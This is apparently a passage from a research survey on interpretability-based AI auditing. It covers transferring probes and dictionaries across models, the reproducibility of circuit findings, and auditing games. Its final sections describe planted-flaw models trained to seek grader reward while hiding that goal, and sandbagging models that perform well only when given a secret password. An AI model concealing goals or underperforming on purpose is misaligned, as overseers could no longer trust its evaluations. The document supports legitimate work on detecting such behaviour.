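Another approach is to learn directly how one model's activations correspond to another's. The connecting layer in model stitching is a map of this kind. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to move tools. Each has the form

T(h) = hP + b

where P is a matrix and b a list of offsets. They ran the same text through a small model A and a larger model B, and chose P and b to make T(h) for A's activation as close as possible to B's. They learned a map from B to A at the same time and penalized the pair whenever a round trip failed to return the starting activation.

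With both maps, an SAE built for A can process B's activations. One map translates an activation down to A, the SAE processes it, and the other map translates the result back up to B. The carried SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than ones trained on B. One reason is that A has fewer dimensions, so the carried SAE can't detect or rebuild anything in B that lies outside the part A's activations map onto. It is more useful as a starting point for a new SAE, which then needs less training. Chen and colleagues also carried over directions that switch the language of a model's replies, which worked well for some languages and badly for others. Both models in each pair came from the same family, such as Gemma-2 2B and 9B, so the results provide little evidence about carrying tools between different developers' models.

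*Train Once, Transfer Where?* tested maps across four families, with 30 pairs of models. Its preferred map is a pure rotation, which may turn activations but not stretch them. If the rows of A and B hold the two models' activations on the same texts, the method finds

R = the rotation that minimizes ‖AR − B‖²

In the toy case, the positions (2, 0) and (1, 1) in model A correspond to (0, 2) and (−1, 1) in model B, which is enough to identify a quarter turn. Applying the same turn to the old probe (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which produces the correct score of 2 on model B.

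When the rotation was fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences, carried probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance on three tasks, including spotting unsafe requests, and 86% on telling true statements from false ones. The same paper compared rotation with Bakker and Louizos's anchor coordinates, using the same kind of probe for both. Median AUROC over four tasks was 82% for rotation and 71% for anchor coordinates. Anchors have the advantage that one list of texts can serve any number of models, but an auditor who has both models at hand would probably do better with a rotation.

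These tasks all concern properties of the text, such as whether a request is unsafe, that don't depend on which model processes it. Sycophancy does depend on the model, since one may agree with a user's mistaken opinion where another disagrees. For sycophancy, the AUROC of standard probes fell from 82% on the target's own activations to 62% after transfer. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups, fell from 78% to 71%.

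Part of this drop comes from differences in the models' behaviour rather than their coordinates. The models often gave in on different prompts, so a probe that had learned when the source model gives in would be wrong about the target even after a perfect translation. On prompts where the user pushed a wrong answer, this disagreement explained nearly all of the simpler probe's loss. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, but the problem applies to audits generally. Auditors care most about behaviour that differs between models, and a probe carried to a new model may still be predicting the behaviour of the model it came from.

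### Why a good fit can still lose the tool

A map's accuracy in predicting the target model's activations on new text can be a misleading measure of how well it carries probes. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, predicted activations better than rotation did but carried probes worse.

This happens because the map was fitted on ordinary prose, where the model's activations vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. Errors in the weak directions add little to the total fitting error, so a flexible map shrinks those directions. The strongest quarter of directions held about 97% of the variation in the fitting sentences, but 40% of one maths probe's weight lay in the other directions. A rotation can't shrink any direction, so it preserves more of such a probe.

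Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, turned this weakness into something an auditor can measure. They used ridge regression, which learns a linear map but penalizes large weights, on 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their main test was the refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when someone adds it to the activations. They compared the carried direction with the target's own:

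recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

E is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses with the direction added, and E₀ is the share without it.

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting texts raised this to 102%, slightly more than the target's own direction achieved. A map fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. An earlier attempt to carry a misalignment direction between model families, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, failed this control because random directions changed behaviour about as much as the carried one.

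They summarize the problem in a coverage score:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Here δ is the tool's direction in the source model, X holds the source model's activations on the fitting texts after subtracting their average, and λ is the strength of the penalty. S leaves a direction almost unchanged if the texts vary a lot along it and shrinks it to zero if they don't vary along it at all. Suppose model A's activations on the fitting texts are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Fitting the map on these texts can show where the first axis goes, but not the second. A probe (1, 0) has a coverage near 1 and will carry over, while a probe (0, 1) has a coverage of 0 and will be mapped to zero.

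Coverage acted almost like a threshold. Refusal directions recovered 99% of the effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, but 4% when it was below 0.8. Auditors can compute coverage without labels from the target model, so a standard could require them to report it. High coverage wouldn't prove that a transfer had succeeded, because coverage doesn't show which pairs of models a linear map describes well. With one fixed set of ordinary fitting texts, coverage didn't correlate with how well refusal carried over between particular pairs.

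Coverage is harder to achieve for hidden behaviour. To carry a refusal direction to another model, an auditor needs requests that models refuse, and these are easy to write. To cover the region where a hidden goal operates, the auditor may need texts that bring out that goal in the model under audit. If the goal appears only after a secret trigger phrase, the auditor has no such texts and may not know any are missing.

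Most of these maps also connect only one chosen layer in each model, and the two layers can be poorly matched. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps several layers of one model to several layers of another. On four datasets, its method transferred a hallucination probe and a steering intervention better than all the methods it was compared with.

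### One adapter for each model

The number of pairwise maps grows quickly with the number of models, and Armstrong and colleagues needed 110 to connect 11 models in every direction. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect each model once to a shared space called the Universal Activation Bus. Each model m has an encoder E_m, which translates its activations into the shared space, and a decoder D_m, which translates back. The model-specific parts are linear maps, and small networks common to all models complete the translation.

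Training starts with a few source models and uses matched positions, points in a text where a token ends in every model's tokenizer. The activations there reflect exactly the same words. Two of the losses, computed after putting each model's activations on a standard scale, are

L_self = ‖D_m(E_m(h_m)) − h_m‖²

L_cross = ‖D_n(E_m(h_m)) − h_n‖²

The first loss penalizes information lost when an activation is converted into the shared space and back into its own model's coordinates. The second penalizes errors when the activation is converted into another model's coordinates instead. The third aligns the models within the shared space by pulling encodings of the same text together and pushing encodings of different texts apart.

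Kim and colleagues then freeze everything. To add a new model u, they train only its own adapters, with the loss

L_new = ‖D_u(E_u(h_u)) − h_u‖² + ‖E_u(h_u) − c‖²

where c is the average of the source models' encodings of the same text. Existing models and tools stay exactly as they were, which would suit a standard, because certifying a tool again after each new model would be tedious. The source models were small ones from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, and the first newcomer was OLMo-2-7B. With 10,000 matched positions of unlabelled text, OLMo's encodings could be matched to another model's encoding of the same text, out of 3,600 candidates, 99.6% of the time. Using ten times as much text hardly helped.

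They reused three kinds of tool. Nine probes trained on the source models' shared encodings had an average AUROC of 95.9% on OLMo, compared with 96.6% on the source models. An SAE trained in the shared space activated similar latents for different models. For a given text and pair of models, about 60% of the latents active for either model were active for both, compared with 0.1% by chance. Finally, they translated other models' activations into those of Qwen2.5-7B and fed them to that model's existing NLA.

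The "sycophancy" probe scored 100%, but it only had to distinguish prompts that challenge an earlier answer from prompts that don't, not predict whether the model would give in. The "toxicity" probe separated toxic online comments from news articles, which differ in many ways besides toxicity. These tests show that the shared space preserves information about the kind of text a model is reading. They are much weaker evidence about the model's own behavior, where *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found the largest losses.

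A simple classifier could tell from the NLA's descriptions which of nine kinds of text a model had read, with 95.3% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and 84.9% for OLMo. These averages hide that almost all of OLMo's loss came from texts about sentiment, which the classifier identified correctly only 6% of the time. A probe in the shared space read sentiment from OLMo without trouble, so the information had reached the shared space but was lost on the way to the description. The classifier also checks only the general kind of text, not whether the details are right, and the first section described an NLA for this same Qwen model that mostly made implausible claims about details.

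### Which models could connect

The largest reservation about the Universal Activation Bus is that it leaves out models that failed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, then used it to pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. To pass, a candidate had to get more than half right. Those that passed scored at least 90%, and those that failed scored at most 5%.

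| Candidate | Correct matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | rejected |

More than half of the candidates failed, including models from Google (Gemma) and Microsoft (Phi). Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference didn't change which models passed. Kim and colleagues later connected ten more models without trouble, but all ten came from the four families that had supplied the source models. A regulator who required this interface would need another way to audit models that can't connect, and a developer might even gain by building one.

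The failures may be due more to the screening method than to the models. Armstrong and colleagues used linear maps to transfer refusal directions into three Gemma-2 models and Phi-3-mini, and recovered at least 97% of the effect on every target. However, they tested older versions than the ones that failed, rescaled activations differently, and fitted their maps on whole prompts.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it worked with Gemma-3-4B. It uses one language model, the decoder, to answer questions about other models' activations. An adapter turns an activation into a few artificial tokens, which the decoder receives as if they were part of its prompt. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reconstruct the text behind the activation. Then the adapter and decoder train together on questions such as "What was this person's profession?"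 For the next model, developers can freeze the decoder and train only a new adapter.

A single decoder based on Qwen3-4B read Gemma-3-4B almost as well as it read Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.354 and 0.369 respectively for how closely its answers matched the reference answers in meaning. Llama's own decoder scored 0.379 on Llama. A Yi model, from another family that failed the screening, had the best result. These adapters are more complex than Kim and colleagues' linear ones, and their task is easier in one respect because they don't have to translate anything back. Still, shared tools may work on a model that fails one screening test.

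*Universal Activation Verbalizer* needs a separate adapter for every layer of every model, was tested only on texts of at most 64 tokens, and is weak at recovering fine details and the gist of a text. Part of its apparent accuracy also comes from the decoder, which after training did fairly well on classification questions even without the adapter's output. An auditor should therefore compare the decoder's answers with and without an activation.

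### One dictionary for several models

With a shared dictionary, auditors would share labels as well as a space. If latent 4,012 meant "the user is asking for medical advice" in every model, someone could write that description once and the whole industry could use it. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained such a dictionary on four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

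Each model m has its own encoder, which turns an activation into a list a_m with one value for every latent in the dictionary, and its own decoder. For every stretch of text, all the models have to use the same K latents. In half of the training steps, the method picks them by

I = the K largest entries of Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖

Dividing each model's values by their length ‖a_m‖ stops a model with large values from determining the result alone. Suppose there are three latents and K is 1. Model A's values are (0, 3, 4) and model B's are (80, 60, 0). Adding them gives (80, 63, 4), so the first latent, which has the largest value in B, is selected. After division, the values are (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), which add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8). The second latent, which is useful to both models, is now selected.

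In the other half of the steps, a single randomly chosen model determines which latents are used. This prepares the dictionary for use with one model, which matters because an auditor examining one company's model shouldn't have to run its competitors' models too. The decoders must then rebuild each model's activation from its own values and from every other model's rescaled values.

Used on one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average. SAEs trained separately for each model explained 83.1%, so sharing preserves 96.6% of their performance. Ognev and colleagues retrained three earlier designs on the same data for comparison:

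- A crosscoder learns one dictionary over several sets of activations at once. Researchers mostly use it to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. It explained 57.4%.
- USAE has one randomly chosen model pick the latents for each batch of text, and all the models rebuild their activations from them. It explained 76.0%.
- SPARC adds up the models' values without balancing them first. It explained 73.2% with all four models running but 61.3% with one, and only 25.1% for Gemma alone.

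New models can be added without changing the dictionary or its descriptions. Ognev and colleagues train only the new model's encoder and decoder, using the latents that the original models select as a guide. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it later, the added model reached about 98% of the performance of its own SAE. A Qwen3.5 model with a partly different architecture reached 97%, and a chat version of the Llama model slightly exceeded its own SAE.

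It is harder to establish whether a shared latent means the same thing in each model. Training pushes the models to select the same latents, so it accounts for part of their agreement. The descriptions are better evidence because training never used them. When a description fitted a latent very clearly in at least one model, it usually fitted in the others too, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1. But only about 17% of the latents tested had such a description.

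The models also use the latents differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent affects what a model writes and found a correlation of only 0.48 between models, which they call a partial functional match. A latent with the same description in two models might affect one model's output far more than the other's. An auditor could use a shared latent to find where two models represent medical advice, for example, but would have to steer each model separately to see what the latent does in it.

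A shared dictionary might also be poorly suited to finding a flaw that only one model has, because it favors latents that help several models at once. If a company's model has an unusual hidden goal, a dictionary frozen before that model existed may have no latent for it. The goal would then fall in the unexplained fifth of the variance or be spread across latents with harmless-sounding labels. Crosscoders reconstruct activations less well, but researchers have used them to look for differences between models, including models from different families, which may be closer to what an audit needs.

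### Replacing an activation with a translated one

Most of these tests measure whether a tool can read a translated activation. A stricter test is to insert the translated activation into the other model and let that model continue computing.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with two small models that share a tokenizer. They learned a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M. The map was excellent by the usual measure, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between translated and real activations. They then gave both models multi-step reasoning questions and replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with translated ones.

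The larger model normally gave the right answer 8.8% of the time. With translated activations, this fell to 0.3%. The translated activations were about 80 times too small in magnitude, but rescaling them raised accuracy only to 0.8%. When Zhang and Xin put the model's own activations back in by the same procedure, the model performed exactly as before, so the procedure didn't cause the drop. Adding a small amount of the translated activation, instead of replacing the original, made no clear difference.

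The larger model was already so poor at the task that the experiment could hardly have detected a small benefit. The damage was clear, though, and it occurred despite a cosine similarity that many people would take as proof of a good translation.

Kim and colleagues had more success when they replaced the receiving model's activation at only the last position of a text. The model then predicted the same next token as it normally would in 72% to 88% of cases. It could still use its own activations from the earlier positions, which probably explains much of the difference.

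The intervention in Armstrong and colleagues' refusal experiments is milder still, because it adds one direction and leaves everything else in place. An auditor who wants to confirm a finding by steering can therefore have some confidence in a direction carried over from another model, if it has outperformed random directions on the model being steered. Conclusions drawn from moving whole activations between models have much less support.

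### What an audit would still have to check

A tool carried from one model to another needs to be tested on the new model. The maths probe on GPT-OSS and the sentiment descriptions for OLMo both failed without an error message, even though the information was present in the target model. A good fit on ordinary text didn't predict success either. An auditor can use coverage to identify maps that are likely to lose a tool, but can confirm that the tool works only by testing it on known cases in the target model.

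The cut-off score also needs checking. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* set a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts in one dataset, but the same cut-off flagged 31% of safe prompts in another. Probes trained directly on the target models had nearly the same problem, so translation wasn't the cause. When the cut-off was set using safe prompts like those being tested, the carried probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of safe ones. That was close to the 86% of unsafe prompts caught by the targets' own probes.

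This testing reduces the benefit of carrying a tool, because an auditor with labeled test cases for the target model could use some of them to train a new probe there. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a carried probe performed about as well as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples, depending on the task, and the paper recommends retraining whenever the original texts are available. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that the 32 requests that improve the map for refusal are enough to build the refusal direction from scratch.

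These experiments also used open models, mostly with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the dictionary results come from the bottom of that range. Carrying tools to leading commercial models may be easier if more capable models resemble each other more, or harder if their designs differ as much as GPT-OSS differs from Llama.

Carrying a tool makes most sense when the labeled texts can't be shared. A government laboratory might build a probe from classified material about weapons and give auditors the probe without the texts. Someone with access to both the classified texts and the company's model would still have to test the probe before anyone relied on it.

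## Whether two auditors reach the same finding on one model

An auditor can avoid reusing tools across models by building a new tool for each one. Even then, a second auditor with the same model and software should reach a compatible finding. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes one finding can hire another auditor, and a regulator who sees company A pass and company B fail can't tell whether the models differ or only the auditors do.

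Two auditors can reach different findings on the same model because interpretability software leaves many choices to its user. The most detailed measurements of how much those choices matter come from circuit analysis.

### One behaviour analyzed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied a standard grammar task on GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit for this task, an analyst also runs a corrupted version of the prompt, with other names. The analyst then scores each connection in the model, called an edge, by how much the answer changes when that edge carries the corrupted activation instead of the original. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total.

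Auditors can reasonably do each step in several ways. Mahale identified seven choices, took every option from published code, and ran the combinations. One of the seven options for the scoring rule crashed on this task because of an error in the library's code, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 produced a finding.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Each statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements because variation in its output would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

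The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose ten analysts study one model, and six make claim A while four make claim B. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 6×5 + 4×3 = 42 agree, so F, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 42/90 = 0.53.

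Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of analyses that support the commonest claim. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

In the example, π* is 0.6. A regulator who tolerates 20% dissent requires at least 0.8, so claim A fails. It would pass if two of the four dissenters changed their minds.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, that the behaviour was in early layers and distributed over many components, had a share of 41.1%, about half of the 80% that the 20% tolerance requires. The next most common, that the behaviour was in late layers and sparse, had a share of 28.5%. A regulator who received both filings would have contradictory accounts of the same model on the same task.

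Vaguer statements reduced disagreement, but not enough. The vaguest statement, meant for a person affected by an automated decision, had only two possible versions, yet 39.5% of pairs still disagreed on it.

### What standardizing one choice would achieve

One remedy for disagreement between auditors is to make them all use the same setting. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if a standard fixed only one choice.

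| Choice fixed by the standard | Options tested | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method (how to disable a connection) | 7 | 70.1% |
| Rule for scoring connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Cut-off for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed (which prompts to sample) | 5 | 73.1% |

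Only the metric makes much difference, and fixing it still leaves most pairs in disagreement.

A regulator who looked only at the circuits could easily standardize the wrong thing. Circuit size ranges from 10 edges to 10,000, and the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounts for 78.8% of that variation (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounts for 0.7%. The regulator would therefore standardize the ablation method, but doing so lowers the flip rate by only three points.

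This happens partly because circuit size depends on the combination of ablation method and type of corrupted prompt. A method that gives a small circuit with one type of corrupted prompt may give a large one with another, so the size can change even when the method is fixed. The claim also depends on where the circuit lies. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

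If every auditor had to report a circuit of the same size, some of the resulting agreement would be uninformative. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to a single claim, but random circuits that large also lead to a single claim because they touch every component in the model. About two-thirds of the analyses behind the most common claim used circuits with 10,000 edges, so its 41.1% share overstates how much the analysts discovered in common. Filability measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something uninformative or false.

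### How far the result can be trusted

Mahale tested one small, old model on one task and doesn't predict whether larger models would do better or worse. A planned repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

The program that turns circuits into claims is also open to challenge, because its author could have chosen the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed to produce disagreement. Mahale fixed the program before the main run and later tried other boundaries, which gave flip rates between 70% and 77%. Dropping size from the claims lowered the rate to 57.3%. These checks don't cover other kinds of claims. Two analysts who disagree about layers might both conclude that the model picks out the name that appears only once, and a regulator may care more about that conclusion than about the layers.

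The discovered circuits carry some information about the model. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of discovered pairs led to conflicting claims, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. Over the whole collection, random pairs conflicted slightly less often than discovered ones, but only because large random circuits all lead to the same claim.

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task, such as continuing A B C D … A B C with D. They searched for the circuit separately with common tokens, rare tokens and tokens in between, and repeated each search, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance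 in all but the smallest model. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. If so, two auditors could report different edges and both be right about the mechanism.

Mahale replies with a test of whether the GPT-2 circuits succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by luck. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.1 = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

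κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Kappa was 0.015, so nearly all the agreement was luck. Mahale takes this to show that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

The reply is weaker than it looks. A third of the 7,561 circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size get about 51% of prompts right. They barely perform the task, so we would expect them to fail on different prompts. The largest circuits get 95% right, so their kappa mostly reflects which few prompts each one misses. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a more direct test, swapping parts between circuits, but they varied only the input, while Mahale varied the search method. Both could be right if changing the prompts leads to equivalent circuits but changing the method leads to different ones.

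The 15,840 analyses also represent different software settings, each counted once, rather than choices made by people. Real auditors would probably choose settings close to the software's defaults, so they would agree more often without being more accurate. But people also differ in ways that no list of settings captures. In other sciences, researchers have given several teams the same data and question to see how much their answers differ. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites one such study, from 2022, in which 95.2% of the variation in the teams' answers remained unexplained.

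### Why competent analysts get different circuits

Sometimes two analysts are answering different questions without realizing it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known published circuit for the same grammar task. Its score compares the circuit with the whole model:

score = 100 × (C_right − C_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

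C and M are the raw scores (logits) that the circuit and the whole model give to the right and wrong names. The original researchers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they disabled whole components or single connections, what replaced the disabled activations, and whether they treated each word position separately. Some versions scored above 100%, and others scored below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms had each used a different combination of such settings.

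Much of the disagreement between auditors arises because they are answering different questions, not because one has made an error. If an auditor replaces an activation with zeros, all its information is lost, including the information that a name should come next. If the auditor instead replaces it with its average over similar prompts, only the information about which name is lost. The circuit found with the first method must therefore include the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while the circuit found with the second need not. A standard could remove this source of disagreement by stating which question auditors should answer.

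Even a precise question can have many correct answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking, for example, for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

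Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

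They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be enough that it predicts the model's behaviour and lets someone change that behaviour. For an audit, the answer depends on the claim being made. An auditor who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit that allows it. But if the auditor wants to certify that a lending model ignores applicants' postcodes, a circuit that leaves out the postcode is poor evidence when another circuit that fits equally well includes it.

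Sampling noise adds to the disagreement between auditors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled a set of prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. The index averaged 0.56 after resampling and 0.80 after rewording the prompts, across three models and three tasks.

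Settings mattered more. In a chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, some reasonable combinations of settings gave circuits whose index with a typical circuit was below 0.1. The Llama models were also less stable than GPT-2 small, so Mahale's choice of a small model may have made circuit analysis look better than it is.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. An auditor could meet such a reporting requirement with existing methods, and would learn which edges to trust. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Neither approach would detect a mistake that occurs in every run.

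### Probes, autoencoders and written descriptions

Probes vary too, though this may matter less. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes by the same procedure, each on a different 500 comments from one dataset. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. Two auditors who collect their own examples could therefore get very different probes.

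An auditor who uses a probe usually reports how it classifies a text, and two probes with different directions can classify most texts the same way. A standard should therefore compare the probes' scores on a common set of texts rather than their weights. If the auditor then steers the model along a probe's direction, the difference in weights matters.

Giving both auditors the same trained sparse autoencoder would remove the instability between seeds, but they would still have to label its latents. Usually a language model writes each label, and a test scores how well the label predicts where the latent is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) repeated this process for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part at a time. It measured consistency by the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if latents keep their scores between runs and near 0 if scores from one run don't predict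 those from the next.

Drawing a different sample of example texts gave a correlation of at most 0.35 across both models and four scoring methods. Changing the collection of texts gave at most 0.41. Changing the language model that writes the labels gave 0.75 and 0.85 for the two models under one scoring method, and between 0.13 and 0.57 under the others. If a standard told auditors to report only latents whose labels score well, two auditors with the same autoencoder could report different latents only because they drew different examples.

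Two auditors can disagree even when they have the same description from a natural-language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses Anthropic's findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers compared transcripts from tests and real use, steered the model, and made test prompts more realistic. Each time, the amount of evaluation awareness in the descriptions changed as expected.

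Šekrst and Geld point out that the same changes would have occurred if the activation recorded only that the prompt looked artificial. One auditor could report that the model believes it is being tested, and another that it has noticed an odd prompt, and both could cite the same descriptions and experiments. To decide between these findings, an auditor would need prompts that look artificial but clearly aren't tests, or realistic prompts that clearly are tests.

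### Guidelines through continuous review

Peer review doesn't reliably settle such disputes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that combine elements of mathematical groups, and concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts elements into subsets, called cosets, and uses those to narrow down the answer.

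In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that two earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. To compare the explanations, they turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input also establishes a network's accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a faster proof, because someone who knows how the network works doesn't have to check every case. Wu and colleagues' own explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

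Wu and colleagues also found a problem with a check that auditors often rely on, which is to alter parts of a network and observe the effects. Stander and colleagues had used this check to support the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which the coset explanation can't be true, the results pointed in the same direction. An intervention can therefore appear to confirm a wrong explanation. The proofs by Wu and colleagues concern networks with a single hidden layer, so auditors of chat models need some other way to settle disagreements.

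Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines that remain open to revision. Software would record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, and warn anyone following the claim if a later study refuted one of those assumptions.

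In an imaginary audit, the auditors check a study of a medical model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. They reproduce the study's results and find its prompts and baselines sound. However, the study measured only how much each component raised the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that the study identified as important have no effect on that difference or reduce it.

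This can happen if, for example, a component raises the probability of both answers from 20% to 30% by making irrelevant words less likely. "Urgent" becomes more likely, but the model's choice between the two answers doesn't change. The auditors reject the study's claim because of its choice of metric, which is also the choice that affected Mahale's claims most.

Although some researchers will think the field's methods change too quickly for standards, Lan and colleagues argue that the guidelines should be minimal and that general approaches such as steering and circuit analysis will outlast particular tools. The platform needs many active users, whom Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them.

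Guidelines of this kind could fill a gap in the filability rule. Mahale asks whoever files a claim to list every defensible setting, with citations, and report how many of the resulting analyses agree. A company could pass by leaving out settings that produce disagreement. In the example with ten analysts, six support claim A, so it fails at 60%. If the company drops the settings that three of the four dissenters used, six of the remaining seven analysts support the claim, and it passes at 86%.

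Someone other than the company therefore has to write the list, and a community of researchers could reasonably do it. But audits would be hard to compare if the list changed whenever researchers learned something new, so a regulator would have to adopt dated versions and require every auditor in a given period to use the same one.

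## Testing audit tools on models with known hidden flaws

A regulator could set a standard for how well audit tools perform instead of keeping a list of approved settings. This option looked most promising in the first section. Testing a tool's performance requires planted-behaviour models, which researchers have trained to have a flaw that the auditor doesn't know about.

### How an auditing game works

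Researchers call such a test an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training and to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the goal.

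People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to AI agents instead. A single agent found the model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and a group of agents that pooled their findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding it. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

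*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. The hidden flaw was sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. The red team submitted five models and chose the tests. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the prompt contained a secret password, which showed that it still had the ability. Benign models had to stay within five points of their original performance, but the red team could give them odd habits to cause false alarms.

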